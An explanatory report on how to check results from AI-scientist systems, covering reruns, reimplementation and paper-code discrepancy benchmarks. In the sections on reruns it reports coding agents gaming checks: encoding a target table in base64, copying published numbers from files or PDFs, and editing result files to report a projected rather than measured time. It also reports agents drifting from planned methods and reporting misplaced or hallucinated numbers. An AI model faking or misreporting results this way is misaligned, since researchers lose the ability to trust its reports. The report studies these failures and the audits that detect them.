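# Rerunning an AI Agent's Code or Rebuilding Its Method from the Text: What Each Check Reveals

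## Three ways to check a computational result

A computational result is a number or figure produced by running a program on data. Scientists expect important results to hold up when someone else works through them again. There is more than one way to do this for a computational result, because the program, the data and the written account of the method are separate, and a checker can reuse some of them and replace others. Since language models became able to program, some of these results have come from an *AI scientist*, a system of language-model agents that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper.

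In an invented example, an AI scientist writes a paper claiming that a classifier that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable learns better if it sees short reviews before long ones. The method section specifies 50,000 reviews, with a tenth set aside for testing, training in order of length, and accuracy averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The paper comes with the reviews in a single file and a repository of three scripts, which prepare the data, train the classifier and score it. Anything that comes with the text, such as code, data, trained models, environment files or logs, is usually called an *artifact*. The results table reports 88.4% accuracy for the short-first classifier, against 86.3% for one that saw the same reviews in random order.

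A checker who runs the three scripts on the supplied file and compares the output with 88.4 and 86.3 is doing a *rerun*. Only the execution is new, with a different person or agent running the scripts on a different machine and day.

In a *reimplementation*, the checker writes new scripts from the written description, without seeing the original code, and runs them on the same file of reviews. The new scripts will differ from the old ones wherever the description leaves a choice open. For instance, the checker may have to decide whether "length" means words or characters.

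A *conceptual replication* tests the same claim with different data, measures or experimental design. The checker might use product reviews, count how many examples each classifier needs to reach 85%, or add a third classifier that trains on the long reviews first.

| Check | Claim | Written method | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | same | same | same | same |
| Reimplementation | same | same | new | same |
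| Conceptual replication | same | same or new | usually new | usually new |

"Data" in the table means the file as the checker receives it. Loading, cleaning, filtering and splitting that file count as "code" because scripts do them, so a reimplementation replaces those steps too.

### Why an agent's paper and code drift apart

The difference between rerunning code and rebuilding a method matters mainly when the text doesn't match the code, and the way an AI scientist works creates many chances for a mismatch. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI and its academic partners. The system generates ideas, discards those too close to existing work, runs experiments, writes a manuscript and passes it to an automated reviewer.

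In the version that starts without a human-written code template, one model (Claude Sonnet 4) writes a plan and a script, and the system runs the script and plots the output. Each attempt becomes a node in a tree. The system extends the tree by debugging attempts that crashed and refining those that worked, in four stages: a first working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which test what each component contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage starts from that node. A separate reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, then drafts the paper from the notes and plots and revises it over several rounds, with feedback from a LaTeX checker and a model that looks at the figures.

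Any given number comes from one of many scripts, and the model that describes that script works largely from notes. The feedback during revision covers formatting and figures, so a method paragraph that misdescribes the training script could plausibly survive every round. The human team did look for such errors when they chose three papers to submit to a workshop, since one criterion was whether the code correctly implemented the proposed idea.

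Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, used a pipeline of six agents in which Claude Code, a coding tool, did the programming and drafted the papers. When the code ran into trouble, the agent moved from the planned method towards something simpler and more familiar, which they call *implementation drift*. One project needed a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. Training hit usage limits after 1% of its steps, and the coding agent rewrote the script around a simpler standard method. It also set its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) where the plan already specified them. At the writing stage, the agent neglected the earliest idea files and worked from recent ones.

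A paper's text and numbers can also stop matching at the very end of the process. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) lists stale tables and other mismatches between paper and evidence among the recurring faults of autonomous research systems. Some developers have responded by treating research records as part of the output. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) delivers its papers with the records that someone else needs to recompute the results.

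Most of what goes wrong here is either a paper-code discrepancy or an undocumented choice. A *paper-code discrepancy* is a meaningful conflict between the method in the paper and the method in the code. An *undocumented choice* is a decision that affects the result but is left out of the paper, such as a filter, a default setting or a way of averaging. An undocumented choice in loading, cleaning, filtering or splitting the data is called *hidden preprocessing*.

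### Reproducibility, replicability and their reversals

The geophysicist Jon Claerbout was worrying about how to check computational results at Stanford around 1990, well before today's AI agents. His group turned seismic recordings into images of the ground below, and the images depended heavily on the software. He wanted colleagues to be able to rebuild the figures in finished work with a single command. Language Log's *Replicability vs. reproducibility* quotes a 1992 paper in which Claerbout and Martin Karrenbach imagined a button on every figure caption that would recalculate the figure from its data, parameters and programs. They called this reproducibility, which is a rerun in the terms above, and they thought a clerk could judge it.

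Writing about epidemiology in 2006, the biostatistician Roger Peng and colleagues kept that sense. They reserved "replication" for work by independent investigators who use their own data, methods, laboratories and instruments. Epidemiological studies are often too expensive to repeat, so Peng's group proposed reproducibility as an attainable minimum.

*Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the first direct swap of "reproducibility" and "replicability" to a 2009 workshop paper by Chris Drummond, who used "replicability" for what others had been calling reproducibility and gave little reason beyond thinking it reasonable. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, adopted the swapped meanings for its article badges, following the vocabulary of physical measurement. Under those rules, a team replicated a result if it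 got the result with the original authors' artifacts, and reproduced it if it built its own.

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) returned to something close to Peng's usage, defining reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the society's two definitions to match other fields, but badges from before mid-May 2020 keep the old meaning. Two articles in ACM's library can therefore both have results labelled "reproduced" under different definitions, and the version number on each badge shows which one applies.

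The terminology is least settled for reimplementation. Under the National Academies' definitions, running new code on old data is neither reproducibility, which requires the same code, nor replicability, which requires new data. Even those who follow Claerbout's terminology disagree about it. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, describes Claerbout's "replicating" as writing new software from the published description, whereas Barba's summary of the same tradition describes replication as collecting new data.

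Several authors have tried to clear up the confusion with finer distinctions. In 2016, Steven Goodman and colleagues proposed three kinds of reproducibility. *Methods reproducibility* means giving enough detail about procedures and data for someone to repeat the procedures exactly. *Results reproducibility* means getting the same results from an independent study that follows the original procedures as closely as possible. *Inferential reproducibility* means drawing the same conclusions from either an independent replication or a reanalysis of the original study.

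Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, separates what the checker uses from how closely the result agrees. The checker may work from the text alone (R1), text and code (R2), text and data (R3), or all of them (R4). Agreement comes in three degrees. If a second run on the film reviews gives every review the same label as before, the *outcome* is reproduced. If some labels change but the same comparison of accuracies still favours short-first training, the *analysis* is reproduced. If the analysis also differs but leads to the same conclusion, only the *interpretation* is reproduced. The separation is useful because "it reproduced" could mean any of these.

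*A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023) uses "reproducibility" for checks on the original data and "replicability" for checks on new data. Reproducibility is *computational* if the checker has the authors' code and data, *recreate* if the code or the exact dataset is missing, and *robustness* if the checker tries other reasonable analyses of the same data. Replicability is *direct* if the design and analysis stay the same and *conceptual* if either changes.

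In *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) make a distinction that most of the others don't. They call it "external repeatability" when an outsider runs the code without examining whether it is correct, and "dependent reproducibility" when the outsider also verifies that the code implements the experiment correctly. The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research, calls a result "robust" if it holds up under a different analysis pipeline on the same data.

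| Source | Rerun | Reimplementation | New data or new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, 2016 to May 2020 | replicability | reproducibility | reproducibility |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproduced | replicated | replicated |
| National Academies | reproducibility | no term | replicability |
| Goodman and colleagues | methods reproducibility | results reproducibility, as Plesser applies it | results or inferential reproducibility |
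| Dreber and Johannesson | computational reproducibility | recreate reproducibility | direct or conceptual replicability |
| Desai and colleagues | external repeatability, or dependent reproducibility | independent reproducibility | direct or conceptual replicability |

The rest of this report uses the terms rerun, reimplementation and conceptual replication, even when a study calls its procedure something else. Conceptual replication is slightly broader here than in economics because it includes checks that change the data but keep the design, which Dreber and Johannesson would call direct. "Reproducibility" on its own is used only as a loose name for the whole subject.

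### What each check can expose

Suppose the film-review paper has four faults. The 88.4 in the table came from an earlier version of the training script. The preparation script discards every review over 400 words, which the paper never mentions. The data file contains many reviews twice, so some test reviews also appear in the training data. The method section describes an unfair comparison in which the short-first classifier gets a tuned learning rate and the other classifier gets a default.

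A rerun would catch the stale number, because the current scripts produce a different one, but it would miss the other problems. The preparation script would drop the long reviews again, and the output would look consistent. A reimplementation from the text would keep the long reviews, and the advantage of short-first training would shrink if it depended on leaving them out. But the new scripts would still read the file with the duplicates, and a checker who followed the method section faithfully would repeat the unfair comparison. A check would need different data to reveal the effect of the duplicates and a different experimental design to reveal the effect of the learning rates.

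In general, a check can expose a fault only if it changes the part that contains the fault. Gundersen makes the related point that running the same code on the same data supports a hypothesis only for that code and that data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* summarises a similar logic that the psychologist Stefan Schmidt worked out for experiments on people. To find out whether a result was an accident of sampling, researchers change how they recruit participants and keep everything else as constant as they can. To find out whether it was an artefact of the setting or the measurements, they change those and keep recruitment the same.

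The rule applies only to comparisons of results, since someone who opens the preparation script may spot the 400-word filter without running anything. A change also doesn't guarantee that the fault will show, because a new script can repeat the old mistake. This seems a real danger when the same language model writes both scripts.

Changing more parts also makes a failure harder to interpret. If short-first training does nothing for product reviews, the original code may have been wrong, the film data may have been odd, or the claim may hold only for films. David Donoho and colleagues, whom Barba quotes, had this worry about reimplementation, because when two independent programs disagree, the only way to find out why is to compare the code and data in detail.

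A successful conceptual replication can be ambiguous too. Desai and colleagues rank this check highest and would generally let its result override those of the lower-ranked checks. That is reasonable when judging whether the claim is true, but not when judging whether the paper's reported results are correct. FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, a guide for researchers who repeat studies, allows that a finding can fail on its original data and still hold in new data. For example, short-first training could help with product reviews, but the 88.4 in the film-review table would still be wrong.

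## Rerunning the supplied code

A checker rerunning the film-review experiment has a paper, a data file and three scripts, and needs a number to compare with 88.4. That takes seven steps: fix the version of the code, build the software environment, obtain the data and any trained models, find the command behind the table entry, run it, extract the number, and compare the two numbers. A mistake in any of the first six steps can look like a fault in the paper.

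Two recent projects ran into most of the possible mistakes in rerunning code. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had people and coding agents rerun experiments from 36 machine-learning papers. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Baek and Pradel (2026) built an agent called Artisan that writes a script to regenerate a given results table, and tried it on 23 software-engineering papers. Both teams used ordinary conference papers, but the steps are the same for the output of an AI scientist.

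### From the repository to a number

Repositories often keep changing after a paper comes out, so the checker first picks one commit (a recorded state of the code) and uses it throughout. The obvious commit can be the wrong one. In HELIX, a project on filling gaps in time series, the shipped code trained on batches of 32 examples. Another revision in the same repository, which matched the architecture in the paper, used batches of 8 and a lower learning rate. An agent that kept the shipped settings got a mean error of 0.153 on one result. A later attempt with the other revision's settings got 0.130, which counted as agreement.

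Rerunning code also requires the language, libraries and drivers in versions that work together. One agent trying to reproduce six object-detection results from a paper on a method called WBMM never managed to install a vision library that ran on the available GPUs, so it had no results. Another session, which had the right versions and build instructions, produced all six without changing the paper's code. Its two scores for drawing boxes around objects were 51.61 and 52.78, against 51.6 and 52.8 in the paper. A failed installation is therefore not evidence against a reported result. Installation is also hard to judge from outside. When three frontier models rated biomedical papers for *ClaroAI-Bench*, they agreed least about environment reconstruction.

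Missing data visibly stops a rerun, but data in the wrong layout may let it finish with wrong results. The code for the paper *Effective Model Pruning* tests models on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Its loader labels each photograph by the folder that holds it, but the 10,000 validation photographs all sit in one folder called "images", so they all got the same label. The agent's run finished without crashing, with a validation loss (a measure of prediction error) of 8.898, compared with 2.303 in the paper. After Wang and colleagues' system added a script that sorts the photographs into class folders, another run gave 2.288. Presumably the original team sorted its own copy but left that step out of the repository, which would make this a case of hidden preprocessing.

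The checker then has to work out which script and settings produced each table entry. Baek and Pradel wrote their own reference scripts for 60 tables and found that a single command could produce only six of the tables. The median script had 57 lines. Sometimes the necessary code is missing. The repository for FlashOptim, an optimizer (the component that updates a model's weights during training), contained the optimizer but not the program that trained and scored a GPT-2 model with it. Filling such gaps took 6,346 added lines, which brought the check much closer to a reimplementation.

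The main dangers during the run are crashes and running out of time. In one repository, evaluation failed just before finishing because the last, incomplete batch of test data came back in a different format from the others. In another, an agent had 24 hours for the whole paper, but at the measured speed each variant of the model would have taken 7 to 92 hours. An agent short of time may cut the experiment down. One ran only 55 of the 100 rounds a simulation called for, though the numbers still matched.

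A run can finish without errors and still yield the wrong figure if the number is extracted incorrectly. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* compares a model's learned formulas with the correct ones by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Some settings have four formulas and therefore four distances. The paper doesn't specify how to combine them, and the repository had no script for that table. An agent reported the sums, 60 for one entry and 188 for another, but the entries should have been the means, 15 and 47.

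Wang and colleagues allowed repairs and told their reproducers to follow the paper wherever it conflicted with the code. That rule is sensible for testing whether the experiment described in the text gives the published number, but it goes beyond a strict rerun, which would execute the conflicting code as it stands. A checker who makes such changes should record which numbers came from untouched code.

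### When two numbers agree

Suppose the scripts finish and print 88.1. Whether that agrees with 88.4 depends on how much the result varies between runs that do everything right, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights. Wang and colleagues write a new measurement as

Y = μ + D + ε

Here μ is the average score that the specified experiment would give over many faithful runs. D is the shift caused by departing from the specification, and ε is the remaining random variation. The published score is also a single observation, so it isn't treated as the true value of μ.

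Averaging over repeated runs reduces ε but does not change D. If a script drops the long film reviews without warning, a hundred runs will all have the same expected shift. A D of zero doesn't prove that the run was faithful, since two different procedures can have the same average score.

Five people reran each experiment on separate servers, starting from the same commit, to estimate μ and the size of ε. They could use coding agents but had to inspect what the agents ran, and they were not allowed to keep repeating valid runs until one came close to the published score. An observation is one complete instance of whatever the paper reports. The film-review table gives an average over five seeds, so each person would have to train five classifiers for one observation.

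The five observations have a mean x̄ and a standard deviation s. The *compatibility interval* is the range within which a new measurement counts as agreeing with them:

x̄ ± the larger of t × s × √(1 + 1/5) and 0.01 × |x̄|

The multiplier t is 2.776, from Student's t-distribution for 95% coverage with five observations. The 1 under the root accounts for variation in the new measurement, and the 1/5 accounts for uncertainty in a mean of only five runs. Apart from the 1% minimum, this is the standard prediction interval for one more observation.

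Suppose the reference runs average 81.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The half-width is 2.776 × 0.4 × √1.2, or about 1.22. This is larger than the 1% minimum of 0.81, so a rerun agrees if it scores between 79.78 and 82.22. A rerun that scores 82.5 fails, even if a higher score is better, because the question is whether the same experiment took place. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the calculated half-width would be only 0.30, so the 1% minimum would apply instead. A confidence interval for the mean would be too narrow for this check. In the first example, it would extend only 0.50 either side of 81.0, and many faithful reruns would fall outside it.

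Checking each score against its own interval can miss a failure when the paper's claim is a comparison. Suppose the reference means for the two film-review classifiers are 88.4 and 86.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. A rerun that gives 87.3 for short-first training and 87.4 for random order passes on both numbers, even though the advantage the paper reports has disappeared. Chance alone would rarely cause this, but a fault that shifted the scores this much would pass the check. For such papers, it would make sense to compute an interval for the difference as well.

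Baek and Pradel avoid the problem by accepting only exact matches and only experiments that give the same output every time. That rules out a lot of machine learning, and also Artisan itself, because it relies on a language model.

### How often the number comes back

The 36 papers in ReproBridge come from 742 that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, selected as spotlights in 2026. Of these, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. Wang and colleagues drew 50 of the 241 at random and dropped 14 because of missing artifacts, heavy computing needs or reliance on closed models. The remaining 36 yielded 1,463 results, each a score for the paper's own method in one of its main tables.

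| Outcome of the human reruns | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the published score | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Ran, but gave an incompatible number | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing artifacts, dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Beyond the available computing power or access | 65 | 4.4% |

Seventy per cent is probably higher than the rate across the field, because these were selected papers with public code, the team had already dropped six for missing artifacts, and the reproducers could make repairs.

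The next stage used only the 1,029 results that had come out right. Claude Opus 5 turned each repository into a repaired package with corrected code, installation scripts, a launcher for each experiment and a guide explaining the choices. Four agents then tried to obtain the results in fresh sessions, starting from either the original repository or the package. A result counted as a success if it fell inside the compatibility interval and passed an audit of how the agent obtained it.

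| Agent | Original repository | Repaired package |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |

People had already reproduced every one of these results, yet nearly a quarter of the agents' attempts from the original repositories failed. A single failed rerun by an agent is therefore weak evidence against a paper, at least until someone has looked at why it failed. The success rate also depends on the width of the interval, and Gemini's rate on the original repositories dropped to 47.7% with an 80% interval instead of the 95% one.

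With the packages, 813 failures became successes across the four agents, but 136 successes became failures, some of them because a package can pass on a wrong choice. Supplying the working directory of an earlier attempt, with the result files removed, takes less work and also helped. On a subset of 12 papers, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 73.9% of results from the original repositories, 81.2% with the working directory, and 93.0% with the full package. An AI scientist already has a working directory when it finishes a paper, so supplying it seems an easy improvement.

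Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) introduced *CORE-Bench*, an older test of the same skill, to measure how accurately agents can reproduce published results from supplied code and data. Agents run the code and answer questions about its output. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, after the model was given a better setup and some grading errors were corrected. Nadgir and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, argue that a high accuracy score leaves other questions open, including whether agents take shortcuts, how reliable they are and how well they handle unfamiliar material. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker agent, solved 62.2% of 45 tasks from the hardest level using the original code and 73.3% using repaired packages in a test by Wang and colleagues.

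### The right number by the wrong route

An agent that can see the published number can report it without running the supplied code. Baek and Pradel discovered this while developing Artisan. One agent took the table it had to regenerate, encoded it in base64 (a scheme that makes text unreadable at a glance), and wrote a script to decode it.

Artisan therefore replaces the digits in the target table with question marks. When the agent submits a script, Artisan runs it in a fresh environment and reveals only the entries that match. A language model then reads the script and rejects it if it merely copies results. The model accepts both *full reproductions*, which run the experiment as completely as possible, and *last-mile reproductions*, which recompute the table from stored raw output. With GPT-5.1, Artisan produced acceptable scripts for 44 of the 60 tables, 24 of them full and 20 last-mile.

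The last-mile scripts deserve less weight. For the film-review paper, such a script might recompute 88.4 from a saved file of predictions, which wouldn't show that the training script still produces those predictions.

Agents can still find a paper's results when the table is hidden from them. Baek and Pradel looked at 30 scripts that copied results. Twelve took them from files in the repository, seven from the text of the paper's PDF and seven from saved notebooks. Three agents inferred the values from the surrounding prose, and one found the preprint online and downloaded it. When the researchers removed the model that reads the scripts, the number of copied tables rose from 2 to 21. That model can't run anything, so it sometimes misjudges a script. It passed three of the 30 scripts that copied results, and it rejected one proper script because it mistook a freshly generated file for a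 stored one.

Wang and colleagues left the published scores visible and checked for cheating afterwards. Their main auditor, an OpenAI model running in the coding tool Codex, traced each matching number back through the output file, the log and the script. A separate process tried to overturn each accusation. In one round of attempts on the original repositories, the audit rejected 330 of 3,473 matching numbers, nearly one in ten, for reasons such as copying a value, measuring something else or choosing among outcomes after seeing them. Comparing the numbers alone would have counted all 330 as successful reruns. With the repaired packages, the audit rejected 39 of 3,859, which suggests that many of the shortcuts happened because the proper method couldn't be found.

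In one of the stranger cases, an agent measured 32.5 seconds for a pass through part of a dataset. After the program had finished, it edited the result files to report 206 seconds, its projection for the full dataset. The measured time would have passed the comparison anyway.

Automated audits also miss invalid outcomes. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid ones, of which the Codex auditor had caught 31. A second auditor, Claude Opus 5, caught 24. Each auditor wrongly flagged four valid outcomes. When the agent under audit was also Opus 5, working from the original repositories, the Codex auditor rejected 43 matches and the Claude auditor rejected none. The study wasn't designed to test whether models audit their own work less strictly, but this difference is a good reason to use an auditor from a different developer.

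### What a rerun finds in the paper

Once the agent's route to a result is controlled, a mismatch can be evidence of a problem in the paper. Artisan helped Baek and Pradel find 20 previously undisclosed inconsistencies in 13 of the 23 papers they studied. In nine cases, the public code or data differed from what the authors had used. Five were transcription errors, four were rounding errors, and two came from faults in the artifact. All 13 papers had a badge certifying that reviewers had found their artifacts reusable. Baek and Pradel reported the 16 cases that went beyond rounding, and the papers' authors confirmed 14 of them.

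Rerunning the code for a paper by an AI scientist first reveals which materials are missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the public releases of 24 research systems. Twenty (83%) include code, but only nine (38%) include random seeds or execution traces, which are records of what the system ran. The survey didn't test whether any of the code still works. Without seeds or traces, a checker who gets a different number may be unable to tell whether a different random draw or a different script caused it.

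A rerun can also reveal that a paper reports numbers no run produced. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested an early version of The AI Scientist, running on GPT-4o, on a small film-recommendation task. Coding errors stopped five of its twelve experiments. The other seven led to manuscripts, four of which contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. The sample is tiny and the system is old, so this rate is weak evidence about current systems.

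Rerunning the code would not expose the errors in one of the seven experiments. The system was testing a new form of cross-validation, which trains and tests a model on different splits of the data. It meant to try a setting called e at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout. The code also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison, so the new method looked better than it possibly could be. Anyone who reran the code would get the same numbers, with e still at 2.

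Newer agents seem to misplace numbers more often than they invent them. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. They labelled 256 numbers by hand and found 53 reported results without proper support in the agent's files. Of those, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other six had no suitable match in the files, though the agent may have computed them and never saved them. After weighting to make the sample representative, misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. The share of all numbers that were wrong was much lower.

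The mistakes are often mundane. One paper reported an error of 0.045, but that number was the standard deviation from another run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Some single-seed results were presented as averages, and one "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

Searching the agent's files for the reported value doesn't catch this, because the value is there. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed such a search. A rerun does better if the checker executes the command for that table entry and compares only its output. Even then, with ReproBridge's minimum tolerance of 1%, anything from about 0.989 to 1.009 would match a reference mean of 0.9992, so two methods with nearly identical scores could swap ranks without the check detecting it.

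Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for the source of a number without rerunning any code. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the result files, and tests whether slightly altered values would match just as well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly sourced. It leaves many sound numbers uncertified, so a missing certification is only weak evidence of a problem, but a checker could still use the program to decide which entries to rerun first. Across 99 papers, it certified an average of 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, and between 8% and 17% of those from each of the other seven.

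### Is a rerun worth the trouble?

Chris Drummond, whose 2009 workshop paper swapped the field's terms, thought reruns were hardly worth having. He believed a result gains support by holding up when the experiment changes, and a rerun is meant to change nothing. He expected that making everyone submit code and data would waste a lot of effort and, at best, help police outright fraud.

The usual argument for rerunning code is that it at least lets other people examine the analysis and see whether the numbers follow from the data. Roger Peng made this argument in a 2011 article in *Science*, which proposed the same minimum standard for computational science that his group had proposed for epidemiology.

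Peng never claimed that a rerun could settle whether a finding is true, so he and Drummond differ mainly on whether it catches enough to justify the effort. Recent evidence on this favours Peng. Most of the inconsistencies that Artisan found were version mix-ups and copying or rounding errors, which have nothing to do with fraud and had already got past reviewers. Policing also seems more valuable when the author is an agent that may copy a result or take one from the wrong run. Drummond's scientific point still holds, because a repository can rerun flawlessly even when the paper misdescribes what the code does. But someone who skips the rerun and goes straight to new data may try to explain a number that was actually a timer reading.

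## Reading the code against the written method

In one experiment from Beel and colleagues' test, the code never varied a setting it was meant to vary. Rerunning the code repeats that kind of fault, but a reader can spot it by comparing the code with the plan.

The checker compares the paper and the code in both directions. First, the checker breaks the method section into separate claims, looks for the code that carries out each one, and marks the claim as matching, conflicting or missing. In the film-review paper, the claims include setting aside a tenth of the reviews for testing, training in order of length, and averaging over five seeds. Then the checker goes through the code and checks whether the paper mentions each step that could affect the result.

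The 400-word filter shows why the second direction is needed. A checker working from the paper looks for the claimed 50,000 reviews, finds the line that loads them, and marks the claim as confirmed. The filter comes a few lines later, and nothing in the paper gives the checker a reason to look for it.

Software can do parts of this. In *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score how well a function in bioinformatics code matches a sentence in the paper. Across 44 recent projects, an average of 22.4% of a project's method sentences had no convincing match. That figure is rough, since the model's judgments matched those of human readers only 79% of the time on ten of the projects. In one false alarm, the code did compute a table of right and wrong predictions, but the model didn't score it because it was in the body of a script instead of in a function.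 Every search also starts from a sentence in the paper, so this method can't find code the paper doesn't mention, such as the 400-word filter.

### What counts as a discrepancy

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) introduced SciCoQA, a benchmark that tests whether language models can check code against the written method. They define a paper-code discrepancy as a conflict that changes the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics, and they distinguish three types of discrepancy.

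In a *difference*, the code does something other than what the paper describes. One paper measures a language model's confidence on a question as the fraction of its sampled answers that are correct, but its code takes the maximum of the answers' scores instead of the mean. If one answer in eight is correct, the code records a confidence of 1 instead of 0.125.

A *code omission* is a step that the paper describes but the code lacks. One paper on federated learning, in which many machines train on their own data and share updates, describes each machine processing several batches per round and adding up the results. In the code, the loop stops after one batch, and the lines that would add up the results are commented out.

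In a *paper omission*, the code contains an important component that the paper leaves out. One paper uses a FiLM layer (short for feature-wise linear modulation), which adjusts the features f inside a neural network:

f̃ = σ ⊙ f + μ

Here σ scales each feature and μ shifts it. In the paper, small networks compute σ and μ, and nothing limits their values. The code passes both through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The layer can therefore shrink a feature but never enlarge it or flip its sign, and it can only shift features upwards. A layer built from the paper would be more flexible. This case could arguably count as a difference too, because the paper's formula implies unlimited values, so the distinction between the types is not entirely clear.

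Discrepancies also fall into six categories by the part of the research they affect. The benchmark's project page, UKP Lab's *SciCoQA* (2026), gives the share of real cases in each.

| Category | What differs | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | order of steps, operations or core logic | 25.0% |
| Loss | definition or terms of the quantity that training minimises | 23.9% |
| Training | learning process, schedule or optimisation | 17.4% |
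| Model | architecture or starting weights | 12.0% |
| Data | use of datasets, preprocessing, augmentation or filtering | 12.0% |
| Evaluation | metrics, evaluation logic or test scripts | 9.8% |

The definition excludes plain bugs, which are faults regardless of what the paper describes. It also excludes default settings that differ from the paper's if a configuration file or command-line option can supply the right ones, and routine engineering, such as adding a tiny number to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

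These exclusions make sense for a benchmark, which would otherwise fill up with trivial differences. But a default setting can matter a lot to someone checking a number, as the batch size and learning rate did in the HELIX project. A checker should probably note such settings too, even if the benchmark wouldn't count them as discrepancies.

### How many discrepancies models find

Real discrepancies between a paper and its code are hard to collect because someone must first notice and report them. Baumgärtner and Gurevych searched 10,636 issues (public bug reports and questions) from 1,890 GitHub repositories, along with 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. Several rounds of filtering, by hand and by language model, left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers. Almost all the papers are about AI, and some of the repositories are reimplementations by people other than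 the original authors.

GPT-5 made small changes to the code of 204 other papers, half of them outside computer science, to provide more cases and cover more fields. This added 543 synthetic discrepancies.

Each of 22 models then received a paper and its code in one prompt and listed the discrepancies it saw. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini found the most real discrepancies, with 43 of the 92 each (46.7%). GPT-5 found 41.3% of the real discrepancies and 70.0% of the synthetic ones, but it had an advantage on the synthetic ones because it had written them.

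Large repositories made the task harder. Across all cases, GPT-5's recall was 77.5% when the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt and 50.7% when it came after the first 131,000.

Precision was much better. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand the discrepancies that three models reported in 20 papers, and pooled the valid ones with those they already knew about. The pool contained 129 discrepancies, not counting minor points, or more than six per paper.

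| Model | Correct reports | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 3 | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 9 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 | 31 | 69.9% | 55.8% |

Even these figures overstate recall, because the 129 discrepancies don't include any that everybody missed. The false reports from GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, often came from misreading the code, for example by failing to connect a variable with the same quantity under another name in the paper. One of Gemini's false reports arose because the conversion from PDF to text had dropped a term from a formula.

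Without the paper, the eight best models' average recall on the real cases fell from 39.9% to 20.8%, so the paper clearly helps, but the models still found about half as many discrepancies. They may have used a summary of the paper, which repositories often contain, or learned about the paper from their training data. Most of the leading models did worst on the newest papers, which fits the training-data explanation. Models can't have trained on a paper that an AI scientist has just written, so recall on such papers could be lower than the benchmark suggests.

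### Why paper omissions are hard to find

Paper omissions make up nearly a third of the real cases, and models find them least often. Across real and synthetic cases combined, GPT-5 found 70.1% of code omissions, 68.0% of differences and 51.6% of paper omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 62.7%, 56.4% and 41.9%, respectively.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute this to an asymmetry between the paper and the code. A paper works as a specification, so everything it describes should be in the code, and each claim gives the checker something to search for. A paper omission has what UKP Lab calls "no textual anchor".

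Starting from the code is also hard, because code is full of details that no paper needs to mention, such as file paths, logging and memory management. The checker has to judge which details matter scientifically. The sigmoid in the FiLM layer is a small, ordinary-looking piece of code in a repository that may have thousands of lines.

The prompt may also have contributed. It excluded information missing from the paper, such as unspecified hyperparameters, and a model could have applied that exclusion too broadly and left out some genuine paper omissions. This probably isn't the main cause, because the prompt also excluded missing implementations, and the models still found code omissions most easily.

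Language models have trouble noticing missing material in general. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could tell what had been removed from a document. They did poorly, but did substantially better when a placeholder marked each gap.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness when models checked clinical notes against consultation transcripts. They tried eight ways of asking a model to judge a note, and none flagged notes with a missing fact reliably more often than complete notes. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped, but two versions of this procedure caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% and 6.2% of complete notes.

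The equivalent for a paper omission is to list what the code does and look for each item in the paper.

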